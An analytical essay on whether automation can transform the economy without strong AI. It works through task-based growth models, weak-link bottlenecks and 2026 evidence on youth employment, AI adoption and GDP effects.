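A system can be a great mathematician even if 99 of every 100 attempts fail, but a failure rate of 1 in 100 would make it a dangerous nurse. Success in mathematics is therefore very weak evidence of reliability in open-ended physical work, and it does not refute skeptics' claims about the limits of AI in such work.

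Landgrebe and Smith consider this kind of limit permanent. They argue that practical know-how is unconscious and that no suitable training data could ever exist. Driving gives some reason to doubt this. Nobody can fully describe how to drive, but companies collected training data by recording cars on the road. In 2021 Smith and Funk thought self-driving vehicles were safe only on simple routes, such as those in mining camps and golf clubs. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through ordinary city traffic. Smith and Funk also said that no self-driving vehicle could be trusted to go anywhere in any weather, and taxis that stay within areas their companies have prepared don't refute that.

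Driving is also easier than most manual work in that a car mostly has to avoid touching things. A roofer's helper has to handle loose tiles on a slope in the wind, and an aide has to move a person who may be in pain or suddenly change her mind.

So the further premise that Smith and Funk need seems much more plausible for some jobs on Nilsson's list than for others. Paralegals, programmers and financial examiners work mainly with words, numbers and code, where AI has repeatedly passed claimed limits. Some of their tasks still require judgment, but these may keep only a few of them employed. Dishwashers, roofers' helpers and home health aides depend on abilities that machines have not yet been shown to match reliably at a competitive price. The planner has reason to expect this second group of jobs to last longer, but none of the impossibility arguments shows that they will last until 2045.

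## Whether the last tasks to be automated matter most

If home health aides and roofers' helpers keep their jobs longest, machines could do almost all other work and still be held up by how fast these people work. Economists disagree about how much a few remaining jobs like these would slow growth, but most of their models share a formula simple enough for the planner to work through by hand.

### How tasks combine

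A task-based growth model treats an economy's output as the joint result of many tasks, such as preparing accounts, lifting patients and laying tiles. How much the economy gets out of them depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If y_i is the amount of task i and Y is total output, then

Y = (average of y_i^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

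When σ is very large, tasks are interchangeable and only their total matters. When σ is close to zero, the economy works like a recipe, in which extra flour is useless without more eggs. The dividing line is 1. Below it, an unlimited amount of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. At σ = 1/2 the exponents become −1 and the formula simplifies to the harmonic mean:

Y = 1 / (average of 1/y_i)

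Suppose a care home's work is half paperwork and half looking after residents, and one unit of each produces an output of 1. Software that does ten times as much paperwork raises output to 1.82. Unlimited paperwork raises it only to 2, because the residents still get the same amount of care. But if the clerks then retrain as aides and are just as good at it, the home provides twice as much care and output reaches 4.

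The same reasoning works for a whole economy. Suppose machines do unlimited amounts of a share β of all tasks. If the workers who used to do those tasks do no other work, the average of 1/y_i falls from 1 to 1 − β, and output rises to 1/(1 − β) times its old level. If they spread evenly over the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − β) times as many workers, and output rises to 1/(1 − β)² times its old level. The last two columns below show the same calculation for σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti (2026) chose for the US economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

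| Share of tasks that become unlimited | Workers stay put, σ = 1/2 | Workers spread out, σ = 1/2 | Workers stay put, σ = 0.3 | Workers spread out, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Someone who thinks automation will transform society without strong AI can point to the 90 percent row. At σ = 1/2, with the displaced workers in new jobs, the economy becomes a hundred times as large while people still do a tenth of the tasks. An economy growing at 2 percent a year would need more than 230 years to grow that much. The bottom row can be cited for the view that strong AI is the turning point, because it is the only row in which output has no limit. In every other row, growth after the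 jump depends on how fast people improve at their remaining tasks.

Later tasks also matter more than earlier ones. If workers don't move between tasks and σ is 1/2, automating the first 1 percent of tasks raises output by about 1 percent, while going from 98 to 99 percent automated doubles it. Economists call the tasks that limit output weak links.

The table exaggerates the gains, because no machine can do an unlimited amount of work. It also leaves out how long automation takes. An economy that took two centuries to reach the 99 percent row would grow at an unremarkable pace throughout.

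### Seventy years of automation without an explosion

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti used this kind of model to measure past automation before simulating the future. They took data on output, capital and labor since 1950 from official US sources. No official series records which tasks machines do, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in the private business sector in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

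US income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year even as the automated share of tasks rose from 33 to 81 percent. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of people's remaining tasks each year. If workers spread out over the tasks that are left, the formula gives annual growth of 1.7/(1 − σ) percent, or 2.4 percent at σ = 0.3. Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year therefore produces steady growth that never becomes explosive.

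Most of the gain from automating a task comes after the switch. Firms switch when a machine becomes as cheap as a person, so they save almost nothing at first. The machine then keeps getting better, which the person would not have done. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, but machines had still improved at the tasks they already did, the sector would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023.

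Their choice of σ rests on two kinds of evidence. The first is estimates of how easily capital replaces labor, an elasticity that puts an upper limit on σ. A review of many such estimates arrived at 0.3, and more recent ones range from about 0.4 to 0.7. The second is the share of business income that goes to computers, which fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. This is what we would expect if σ is below 1, because then spending shifts from things that become plentiful and cheap to things that are still scarce.

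The ChatGPT figures are the weakest part. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and in their own checks, the estimated minimum gap between the improvement of machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1 if machines took over tasks at half the rate ChatGPT reported. They also mark the paper as preliminary. The January 2026 version put output 19 percent above trend in 2060, and the March version lowered this to 13 percent.

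### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add to their model research that improves the machines, and machines can do more and more of this research themselves. They run the model with two sets of numbers. The first extends past trends across the whole private sector. In that run, growth rises from 2 percent to only about 2.5 percent by 2075, and the planner would hardly notice the increase by 2045.

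In this future, they compare an economy that eventually automates every task with one in which people must always do 3 percent of them. Growth explodes in the first economy and eventually falls to about 0.5 percent in the second, the rate at which they assume people improve. But the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. So if automation keeps its historical pace, knowing whether machines can ever do everything would hardly help a planner predict 2045.

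In the second set of numbers, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. No real economy can have infinite income, so the model stops being usable at that point. Growth is faster in later simulations, reaching 13 percent by 2040 according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post that criticizes the model.

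This second scenario starts with growth of 4.2 percent, well above the US economy's past rate, so it is best read as an illustration of what would happen if all machines began to improve like computers. Even then, the growth explosion takes decades, because the economy's weak links limit growth until they are automated.

The long-run result of the first future is less secure than its near-term forecast. Jones and Tonetti sum up the feedback from automation to research and back in one number, and growth explodes if that number exceeds 1. The figure is 0.95 for the private sector and 2.06 for computers. Slightly faster automation would push the private-sector figure above 1, although the explosion would still be very far off.

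### What unlimited software would be worth

The best-known results from this work concern a single burst of automation. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. In slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concluded that infinite software would make the country "just 2% richer". That figure assumes σ = 1/2, and at σ = 0.3 the gain is less than 1 percent.

Jones and Tonetti run the same calculation for all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. They assume that this earns half of all pay, or about a third of GDP. With s as that share, output rises to

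(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

of its old level. For s = 1/3 and σ = 0.3, unlimited cognitive work makes the economy only about 18 percent larger. An article by Jones gives a similar figure of 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published it. That article counts cognitive labor as half of all inputs, not a third, and the formula then gives 19 percent only if σ is as low as 0.2.

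These numbers assume that the workers replaced by machines, who make up half the workforce measured by pay, do nothing afterwards. If they instead took up the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48 percent at σ = 0.3, and the economy would double at σ = 1/2. Few accountants would make good electricians, so the true gain probably lies between the results for idle workers and perfectly retrained ones. How much a country gets out of AI therefore depends in large part on its technical colleges, and the slower people retrain, the closer the planner's country stays to a gain of 18 percent.

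### Models in which machines can do everything

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the basic argument about AI and weak links in 2019. In their model, as Jones and Tonetti describe it, machines don't get better at the tasks they already do, and growth comes from automation steadily spreading to new ones. Bottlenecks may limit growth permanently, but explosive growth is possible, depending on whether AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions a more recent model in which growth can explode even though bottlenecks remain, if automation advances fast enough.

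Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask what happens to wages as well as output. They define AGI as the ability to perform all the tasks that people can, and rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs for them. Adding up a spreadsheet needs very little, and walking over rough ground needs a lot. Each year machines can handle more complex tasks, but they can eventually do all human work only if there is a limit to how complex that work gets.

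In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can start to fall well before machines can do every task. Suppose machines can do three times as much work as people can. As long as machines can handle fewer than three quarters of the tasks, people are scarce and well paid, because only they can do the rest. Beyond that share, there are more workers than the human-only tasks require. Firms put the extra workers on tasks that machines can also do, and competition holds everyone's pay down to the cost of having a machine do the same work. Wages recover if investors build enough machines to make people scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

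They simulate four futures. With business as usual, machines automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never finish, so output and wages rise at roughly their past pace. Machines can do everything within 20 years in the baseline AGI scenario, which is close to the planner's horizon, and within five years in the aggressive scenario. Growth in these two scenarios is about ten times as fast as with business as usual, and fastest in the aggressive one, but wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large block of work, perhaps most office jobs, then stalls on the many harder tasks that remain. Wages also collapse, but they recover and grow again once investment catches up.

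The tenfold growth in these scenarios requires full automation, but wages can fall without it. Society could also reserve some jobs for humans, such as priests and judges. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic" jobs could keep wages rising even after machines can do everything.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes AGI already exists and divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, perhaps including hospitality and live performance, can stay the same size without limiting growth. As computing power grows, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Output then grows as fast as computing power, or faster if AI also does scientific research.

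In this model, growth depends on automating every task that the economy can't grow without. Whether machines can do those tasks is a much better question for the planner than whether they can do everything. Growth would suffer a great deal if nobody built a machine that could maintain power lines, but it might not suffer at all if nobody built one that could play professional football or run a good pub.

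Pay in this world can't exceed the cost of the computing that would replace the worker, so labor's share of income falls toward zero as computing expands. The fall needn't be quick. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers perform about 10^21 operations a second and a single human brain 10^16 to 10^18. At those rates, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the computing power of all the computers. If a lack of computing power limits automation, labor's share falls gradually, but if computers are plentiful and firms are waiting for new algorithms, pay in each occupation can drop suddenly as soon as a program can do its last task.

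Restrepo also finds that total wages would be higher than before AGI, which seems to contradict the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh. Much of the difference comes from what they compare the AGI world with. Restrepo compares it with a world that has no computing power at all, whereas Korinek and Suh compare it with an economy in which workers are scarce and have plenty of machines to work with, which is more like the economy of 2026. Restrepo argues that workers could always set up a zone without AGI and carry on as before, so they can't end up worse off as a group. But they would need land and energy, and he accepts that the argument fails if they have to compete with AI companies for those.

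Jones and Tonetti list Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), which links AI development to the wider economy, among the models in which AI can cause explosive growth by automating the production of both goods and ideas. Its most dramatic outcomes therefore also depend on nearly all tasks being automated.

### Forecasts that stop well short of full automation

At the other extreme is Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, reported in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. The figure fell below 0.53 percent once Acemoglu allowed for tasks that are hard to learn because they depend on context and have no clear measure of success. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of the inputs and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points *a year*, more than ten times as much. Neither estimate involves full automation. Acemoglu's result rests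 on AI helping with few tasks and saving little on each, so it doesn't apply to a world with strong AI, and proof that strong AI was feasible in principle wouldn't change it.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the Anthropic Institute, cover the range between these extremes. Their model runs from 2026 to 2030, sets σ at 0.5 and assumes that AI does only cognitive work, with no advances in robots. In their modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. The figure is 8.3 percent in the substantial scenario and 32 percent in the extreme one. They attach no probabilities to the three scenarios. When they ran the model with the median answers from a survey of 10,980 American adults, the result was close to the substantial scenario.

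In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15 percent in a year. Workers' share of all income falls from 60 percent today to 45 percent by then, and almost a fifth of people in cognitive occupations have lost their jobs and are looking for new ones. This AI would not count as strong AI under Nilsson's employment test, because dishwashers, roofers' helpers and home health aides all keep their jobs.

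Charles Jones worked on both papers, yet unlimited cognitive work adds 18 percent to GDP in one, while half of it adds 32 percent in the other. The simple formula can roughly reconcile these figures. If cognitive work is a third of GDP, half of it is a sixth. At σ = 1/2, unlimited output in that sixth adds 20 percent if the displaced workers stay idle and about 41 percent if they all find equally productive work elsewhere. The 32 percent falls between these estimates. The scenario is extreme because the economy gets the whole gain within a few years. Growth of 15 percent would presumably fade once AI ran out of cognitive tasks to automate, unless robots were ready to take over the physical ones.

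### Whether the past is a good guide

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) doubts that numbers from the past seventy years apply to AI at all. A growth economist could have written down most of the Jones and Tonetti model ten years ago, and its data can't reflect what researchers have learned about AI since then. Unlimited cognitive work adds 18 percent to GDP at σ = 0.3 but more than triples it at σ = 3/4, and at 1 or above the gain has no limit. Nobody has measured σ in an economy where one system can work on both contracts and chemistry, so the planner should treat 0.3 as a reasonable guess.

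Coey also objects that research in this model improves machines for every task, whereas real companies would aim it at the bottlenecks. If AI did everything in a hospital except lift patients, anyone who built a lifting robot would make a fortune. This is a good point, though the model already includes part of it, because rising wages lead firms to adopt machines that were too expensive before. Coey suggests adding a growing stock of digital workers to the model, but they would help most with jobs they can do, and they can't lift patients. His suggestion that AI may make people better at the bottleneck tasks seems more promising. If an aide with AI can look after twice as many clients, twice as much of the bottleneck task gets done without automating it.

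The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects faster change. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor expects AI to beat people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth, general-purpose robots to arrive around the same time, and the economy to be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. After that, σ between human and automated tasks would no longer matter, because the remaining bottlenecks would be things like energy.

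The forecast for 2045 depends far more on whether machines can do 99 percent of tasks by then than on whether they ever do all of them. At the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, going from 81 to 99 percent automation would take about 170 years. If AI did it by 2045, and machines could do unlimited amounts of the automated work, the formula with σ = 0.3 implies that output would rise more than sixtyfold, or about 25 percent a year on average, even though people would still do 1 percent of the tasks.

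The evidence for such speed is much better for office work than for physical work. Bayesian Investor relies partly on METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete has risen quickly, and claims that the pattern will extend to physical tasks. But METR's tasks are mostly in software, where failed attempts waste little time or money. The blogger argues that robots now mainly need ordinary hardware engineering plus more computing and data. That may be right, but four years is very little time to design, test and build enough robots to change a whole economy's growth rate.

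### Physical work and human checking

Korinek and colleagues find that physical tasks hold back research as well as production. AI can do more and more of the thinking, but someone still has to run the experiments. In all three of their scenarios, faster research adds well under 1 percent to labor productivity by 2030. They call this result surprising and say it is probably a lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that AI research is also held back if people's share of its tasks shrinks too slowly.

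People may also remain a bottleneck because someone has to check what the machines do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls verification the ultimate weak link and argues that even if AI does 99 percent of the work, the last 1 percent of essential human oversight would prevent a growth explosion. This follows from the formula. But an economy that automated 99 percent of its work and no more could still grow to a hundred times its original size, even if the people the machines replaced found no other work.

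Checking also differs from lifting patients because firms can choose to do less of it. A company that reviews every tenth contract instead of every contract removes most of its bottleneck but takes on more risk. Competition will push firms to check less, though laws may require them to check more. In some fields computers can do the checking themselves, as Lean does for mathematical proofs. Human checking will probably slow growth most in medicine, law and finance, where mistakes are expensive and someone must be held responsible for them.

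Some bottlenecks would remain even with strong AI. Conversable Economist points out that AI can't create more land or natural resources, and that organizations and politics also take time to adapt. So even the "unlimited" entry in the bottom row of the table has a limit in practice, though perhaps a very distant one.

### Large changes without much growth

Growth can stay near 2 percent while the people who earn the income change completely, so a planner who watched only GDP could conclude that AI had little effect. Korinek and Suh provide the bleakest example. If production depends on something that nobody can make more of, such as minerals, that bottleneck can cause the economy to stagnate and wages to collapse.

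With weak links, automation affects capital's share of income in two opposite ways. Better machines lower it by making automated work cheaper, while automating more tasks raises it. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that when tasks complement each other, the second effect is larger and capital's share grows. In the long-run simulations of Jones and Tonetti, capital receives all income if machines eventually do every task, but its share eventually falls to zero if people must always do 3 percent of tasks, because their labor is then the only scarce input. Full automation matters even more for who gets the income than for how much of it there is, although in the slower of the two futures this difference would take generations to appear.

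For individual occupations it could appear much sooner. Jones contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, but there are more of them today and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Automating three quarters of a job can raise the pay for the rest. A driver whose car can do the entire job has no tasks left to be paid for. Replacing drivers doesn't require strong AI, since a system that can only drive is enough.

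The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues shows the same divide between whole groups of jobs. By 2030, pay in management, professional, sales and office jobs is 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and pay in all other jobs is 34 percent higher. Displaced office workers do move into physical work, so the planner had reason to fear that they would lower wages there, but a richer economy needs so much more of that work that wages rise anyway. The result depends on robots not improving much, which is why the scenario stops in 2030. It therefore doesn't cover most of the career of someone starting an electrician's apprenticeship now.

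Power can also shift without growth. Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, because breaking one link is enough to break the chain. Suppose an economy has ten equal tasks and its output is the harmonic mean of their productivities. If AI makes one task ten times as productive, output rises by about 10 percent. If an attacker uses AI to cut one task to a tenth of its productivity, say by disabling the payment system, output falls by about 47 percent. The attacker's AI has to be very good at breaking into computers, but it doesn't have to be good at anything else.

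## What data on jobs and productivity show so far

If automation can change society without strong AI, there should be some sign of it by now. No system on sale in 2026 would pass Nilsson's employment test, so any effect AI has had on jobs and output so far has come without strong AI. The best evidence of an effect is that people in their early twenties are getting fewer jobs in the occupations where AI is most useful. Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused, and they have found little effect on total employment and productivity.

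### Young people in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms that employ more than 26 million people. They followed one set of these firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do or speed up, divided the ranking into fifths, and measured how employment in each fifth had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

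| Employees | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All | up about 6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | up about 4% |
| Aged 22 to 25, all occupations | down about 2% |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | up about 10% |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | down about 11% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report no widespread displacement, because employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is still growing. Their best-known figure is a 19 percent gap among young workers. For every 100 who had an exposed job in 2022, there are now 89, but there would be 110 if young workers' employment in exposed jobs had grown as fast as in less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

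The actual fall in young people's jobs is 11 percent, so the 19 percent doesn't mean that AI has taken a fifth of them. The comparison may also exaggerate the loss. When a graduate becomes a trainee electrician instead of a programmer, employment falls in one group and rises in the other, so the same person is counted twice in the gap.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI have become less likely to leave. Base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares, has hardly changed.

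The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether people ask Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people mainly have Claude do the task. It did not fall in the same way where people mainly ask for help, and workers over 40 did slightly better in those occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces what people learn from textbooks and adds to the value of what they learn on the job. For example, a new accountant knows the tax rules but not yet which clients tend to forget to report a second income.

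### Interest rates, degrees and the pandemic

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so higher borrowing costs could have reduced hiring at about the same time. To test this and other explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used firms with records back to 2018 to compare the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed. They then adjusted for other differences between the occupations.

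| What the comparison allows for | Shortfall for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates had stabilized and begun to fall. However, the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate the harm that higher rates did to office work.

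Education is a more serious competing explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the remaining 8 points are not statistically distinguishable from zero. AI may be best at reproducing the textbook knowledge used in jobs that need a degree, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Or something else may have hurt graduates, such as poor schooling during the pandemic. These possibilities are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of the workforce in any of the least exposed occupations. But education can't be the whole explanation, because among occupations with few graduates, employment of young people still fell in the most exposed ones and grew in the least exposed.

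The pandemic makes the timing harder to interpret, because exposed occupations boomed in 2020 and some later decline was likely. By November 2022 they had returned to roughly their relative position of 2018 and 2019. They then fell about 17 points further, which a return to normal would not explain.

The gap may also be smaller in the country as a whole than at ADP's clients, which are larger than the average firm. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, whose estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero. Some of the difference may come from changes in how the bureau weights its survey. Results from the two sources are very similar for professional, information and financial services, where the gap is more than 20 points in both, but they differ for education, health and public administration. On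 this evidence, a planner could reasonably worry about jobs for young accountants but has no reason to train fewer nurses.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors say that they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. Their figures show a gap of 15 percent in July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and 19 percent by June 2026. The gap grew by an average of almost half a percentage point a month until July 2025 and by slightly less after that, although AI improved enormously in the final year. If AI's abilities drove the gap directly, we would expect it to have widened faster in that year. Either something else explains much of the gap, or it depends more on how quickly firms change their hiring than on what the newest systems can do.

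### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

An occupation can be highly exposed to AI even if nobody in a particular office uses it, so comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is a better test. Denmark has the records needed to make that comparison. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after chatbots arrived.

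They found no effect on earnings or hours, even among people who used chatbots every day or reported large productivity gains. Their estimates are precise enough to rule out an average change of more than 2 percent. The 2025 version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, had already reported minimal effects, and the update mainly adds evidence about what did change. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, 93 percent of workers had tried them and 19 percent said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the saved time on other parts of their job. Some got new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written, the kind of work Narayanan and Kapoor expect to grow.

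Humlum and Vestergaard also found a decline in young people's employment in Denmark's exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost young workers at about the same rates as workplaces that didn't. This is the best evidence that something other than AI caused at least part of the decline.

AI could still be the cause in ways such a comparison would miss. Firms that don't yet use AI may hire fewer beginners because they expect to need fewer soon, as in Jedlička's bank-run analogy. Or firms that use AI may win business from firms that don't, so the job losses appear at their rivals. The Danish records also end in 2024, before AI agents could do long pieces of work on their own.

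Later research from other countries suggests that firms are changing whom they employ more than how many people they employ. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) used 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries to compare the foreign branches of companies that had adopted AI with similar branches of other companies. The share of junior staff fell at the adopters' branches, mainly because they added senior staff rather than because they employed fewer juniors. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen most in occupations exposed to AI. But contract terminations have also fallen, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily is not significantly different from employment elsewhere.

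In 2026, Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that the year's graduates might face their highest unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked the official survey for June, July and August. They compared those months with earlier summers because unemployment among new graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year. New graduates' unemployment did not spike, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

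This is compatible with the payroll data. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop isn't unemployed, but is worse off. The official survey also covers few people of any given age and occupation, so a modest rise in unemployment could go unnoticed. But so far there is no mass unemployment among graduates, which would be hard to miss.

Reviews of this research differ mostly in emphasis. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford institute SIEPR, concludes that AI's effect on total employment is probably small but that AI may be partly to blame for a hard job market for graduates. A review from Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. The Danish result lends weight to the Brookings view, but the American gap tracks the use of AI to automate work, which is hard to explain if AI played no part.

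The effects are small partly because most firms still use AI lightly. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 executives, which found that adoption was widespread but shallow, consisting mainly of subscriptions at most firms. The executives expected AI to reduce employment slightly in the near term. Large companies expected to cut more routine clerical jobs, while small ones expected to add more technical jobs.

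### What became of the 47 percent

In 2013, long before ChatGPT, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at risk of automation within about two decades. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh 2017) describes their method. At a workshop, a small group of economists and machine learning researchers chose 70 occupations they felt confident about and labeled 37 of them as automatable and the rest as not. A computer program trained on these labels then classified all 702 occupations in the study. The 47 percent estimate therefore depends heavily on a small group's judgments about 70 occupations.

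Frey and Osborne's 47 percent was an estimate of how many jobs machines would be able to do within two decades, a period that ends in about 2033. It didn't predict how many employers would use the machines. Many readers took it as a forecast of unemployment, and read that way it looks badly wrong, because the American economy had over 20 million more jobs in 2025 than in 2013. In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks within each job instead of treating an occupation as a unit. They estimated that only 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk, because most jobs in threatened occupations include something that is hard to automate.

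Frey and Osborne were also wrong about some of the jobs they considered safe. They expected creative work to resist automation, along with work that needs dexterity or social skill, but language models are now much better at writing and programming than robots are at roofing. Their program gave accountants a 94 percent chance of being automatable, which still seems plausible, but gave software developers only about 4 percent. Employment of young people has since fallen in exposed occupations, including software development.

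In early 2017, Walsh asked larger groups to label the same 70 occupations. On average, robotics experts thought 29 were at risk within two decades, AI experts 31, and readers of a news website 36.5. He also asked when there would be an even chance that a machine could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The experts' median answer was in the 2060s, and the readers' was 2039. The experts expected such machines more than twenty years later than the readers did, but listed only about five to eight fewer occupations as at risk. The survey recorded only opinions, but the experts evidently thought that two fifths of the occupations could be automated without AI of anything like human breadth.

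### From faster coding to finished projects

AI should be raising productivity in software first, because programmers use it heavily and can test what it produces. But the gain has become harder to measure as the tools have improved. In an experiment that METR ran from February to June 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. That result is now mainly of historical interest. In a larger follow-up that began in August 2025, 57 programmers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one (METR 2026).

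The ten programmers who had also taken part in the first experiment now finished about 18 percent faster with AI, and the new recruits about 4 percent faster. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no gain. METR still thinks the true gain is probably larger, because 30 to 50 percent of the programmers said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged some people. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

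These experiments measured how much AI helps a programmer with a task, but agents can now finish some whole projects, such as the operating system that Google's agents wrote and the translation of a 500,000-line program. Sarma and colleagues also say that if AI can complete software projects of several weeks without help, that is a reason to rethink forecasts of a long wait for AGI. The translation probably comes close to meeting that condition, since it would take a team of programmers months.

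Completing a project is only part of a job. Someone also has to decide that the program needs translating, and someone has to answer the customer who finds a fault in it. The research agents whose papers reviewers rejected show how much can go wrong when the goal is less clear. Employment data so far give little idea of how project-length agents will affect jobs, because the Danish records end too early and the American payroll data cover only the first months in which firms could use the most capable agents.

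### What the AI boom has added to GDP

Most of the growth of the American economy is unrelated to what AI can do, though newspapers sometimes present it as proof that AI is already transforming the economy. When a company builds a data center, the construction work counts toward GDP immediately, just as it would for a warehouse, even if nobody ever uses the data center's AI.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Harvard economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how the AI boom has affected GDP and unemployment. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but he found that the construction boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Extra spending equal to about 1 percent of GDP went to imported equipment, which adds to production in other countries. AI has also raised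 share prices, and shareholders who feel richer spend more. Including this spending, Furman estimated that the boom has raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 points.

These figures are much smaller than one that circulated widely in 2025. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported Furman's calculation that the American economy would barely have grown without investment in data centers and information technology. That calculation only left out the investment. The later calculation also removes the imports that came with it and allows for the housing and other construction that lower interest rates would have encouraged. Furman warns in *What If?* that the Fed's model tends to produce small responses and may understate some effects, so 0.6 percent could be too low.

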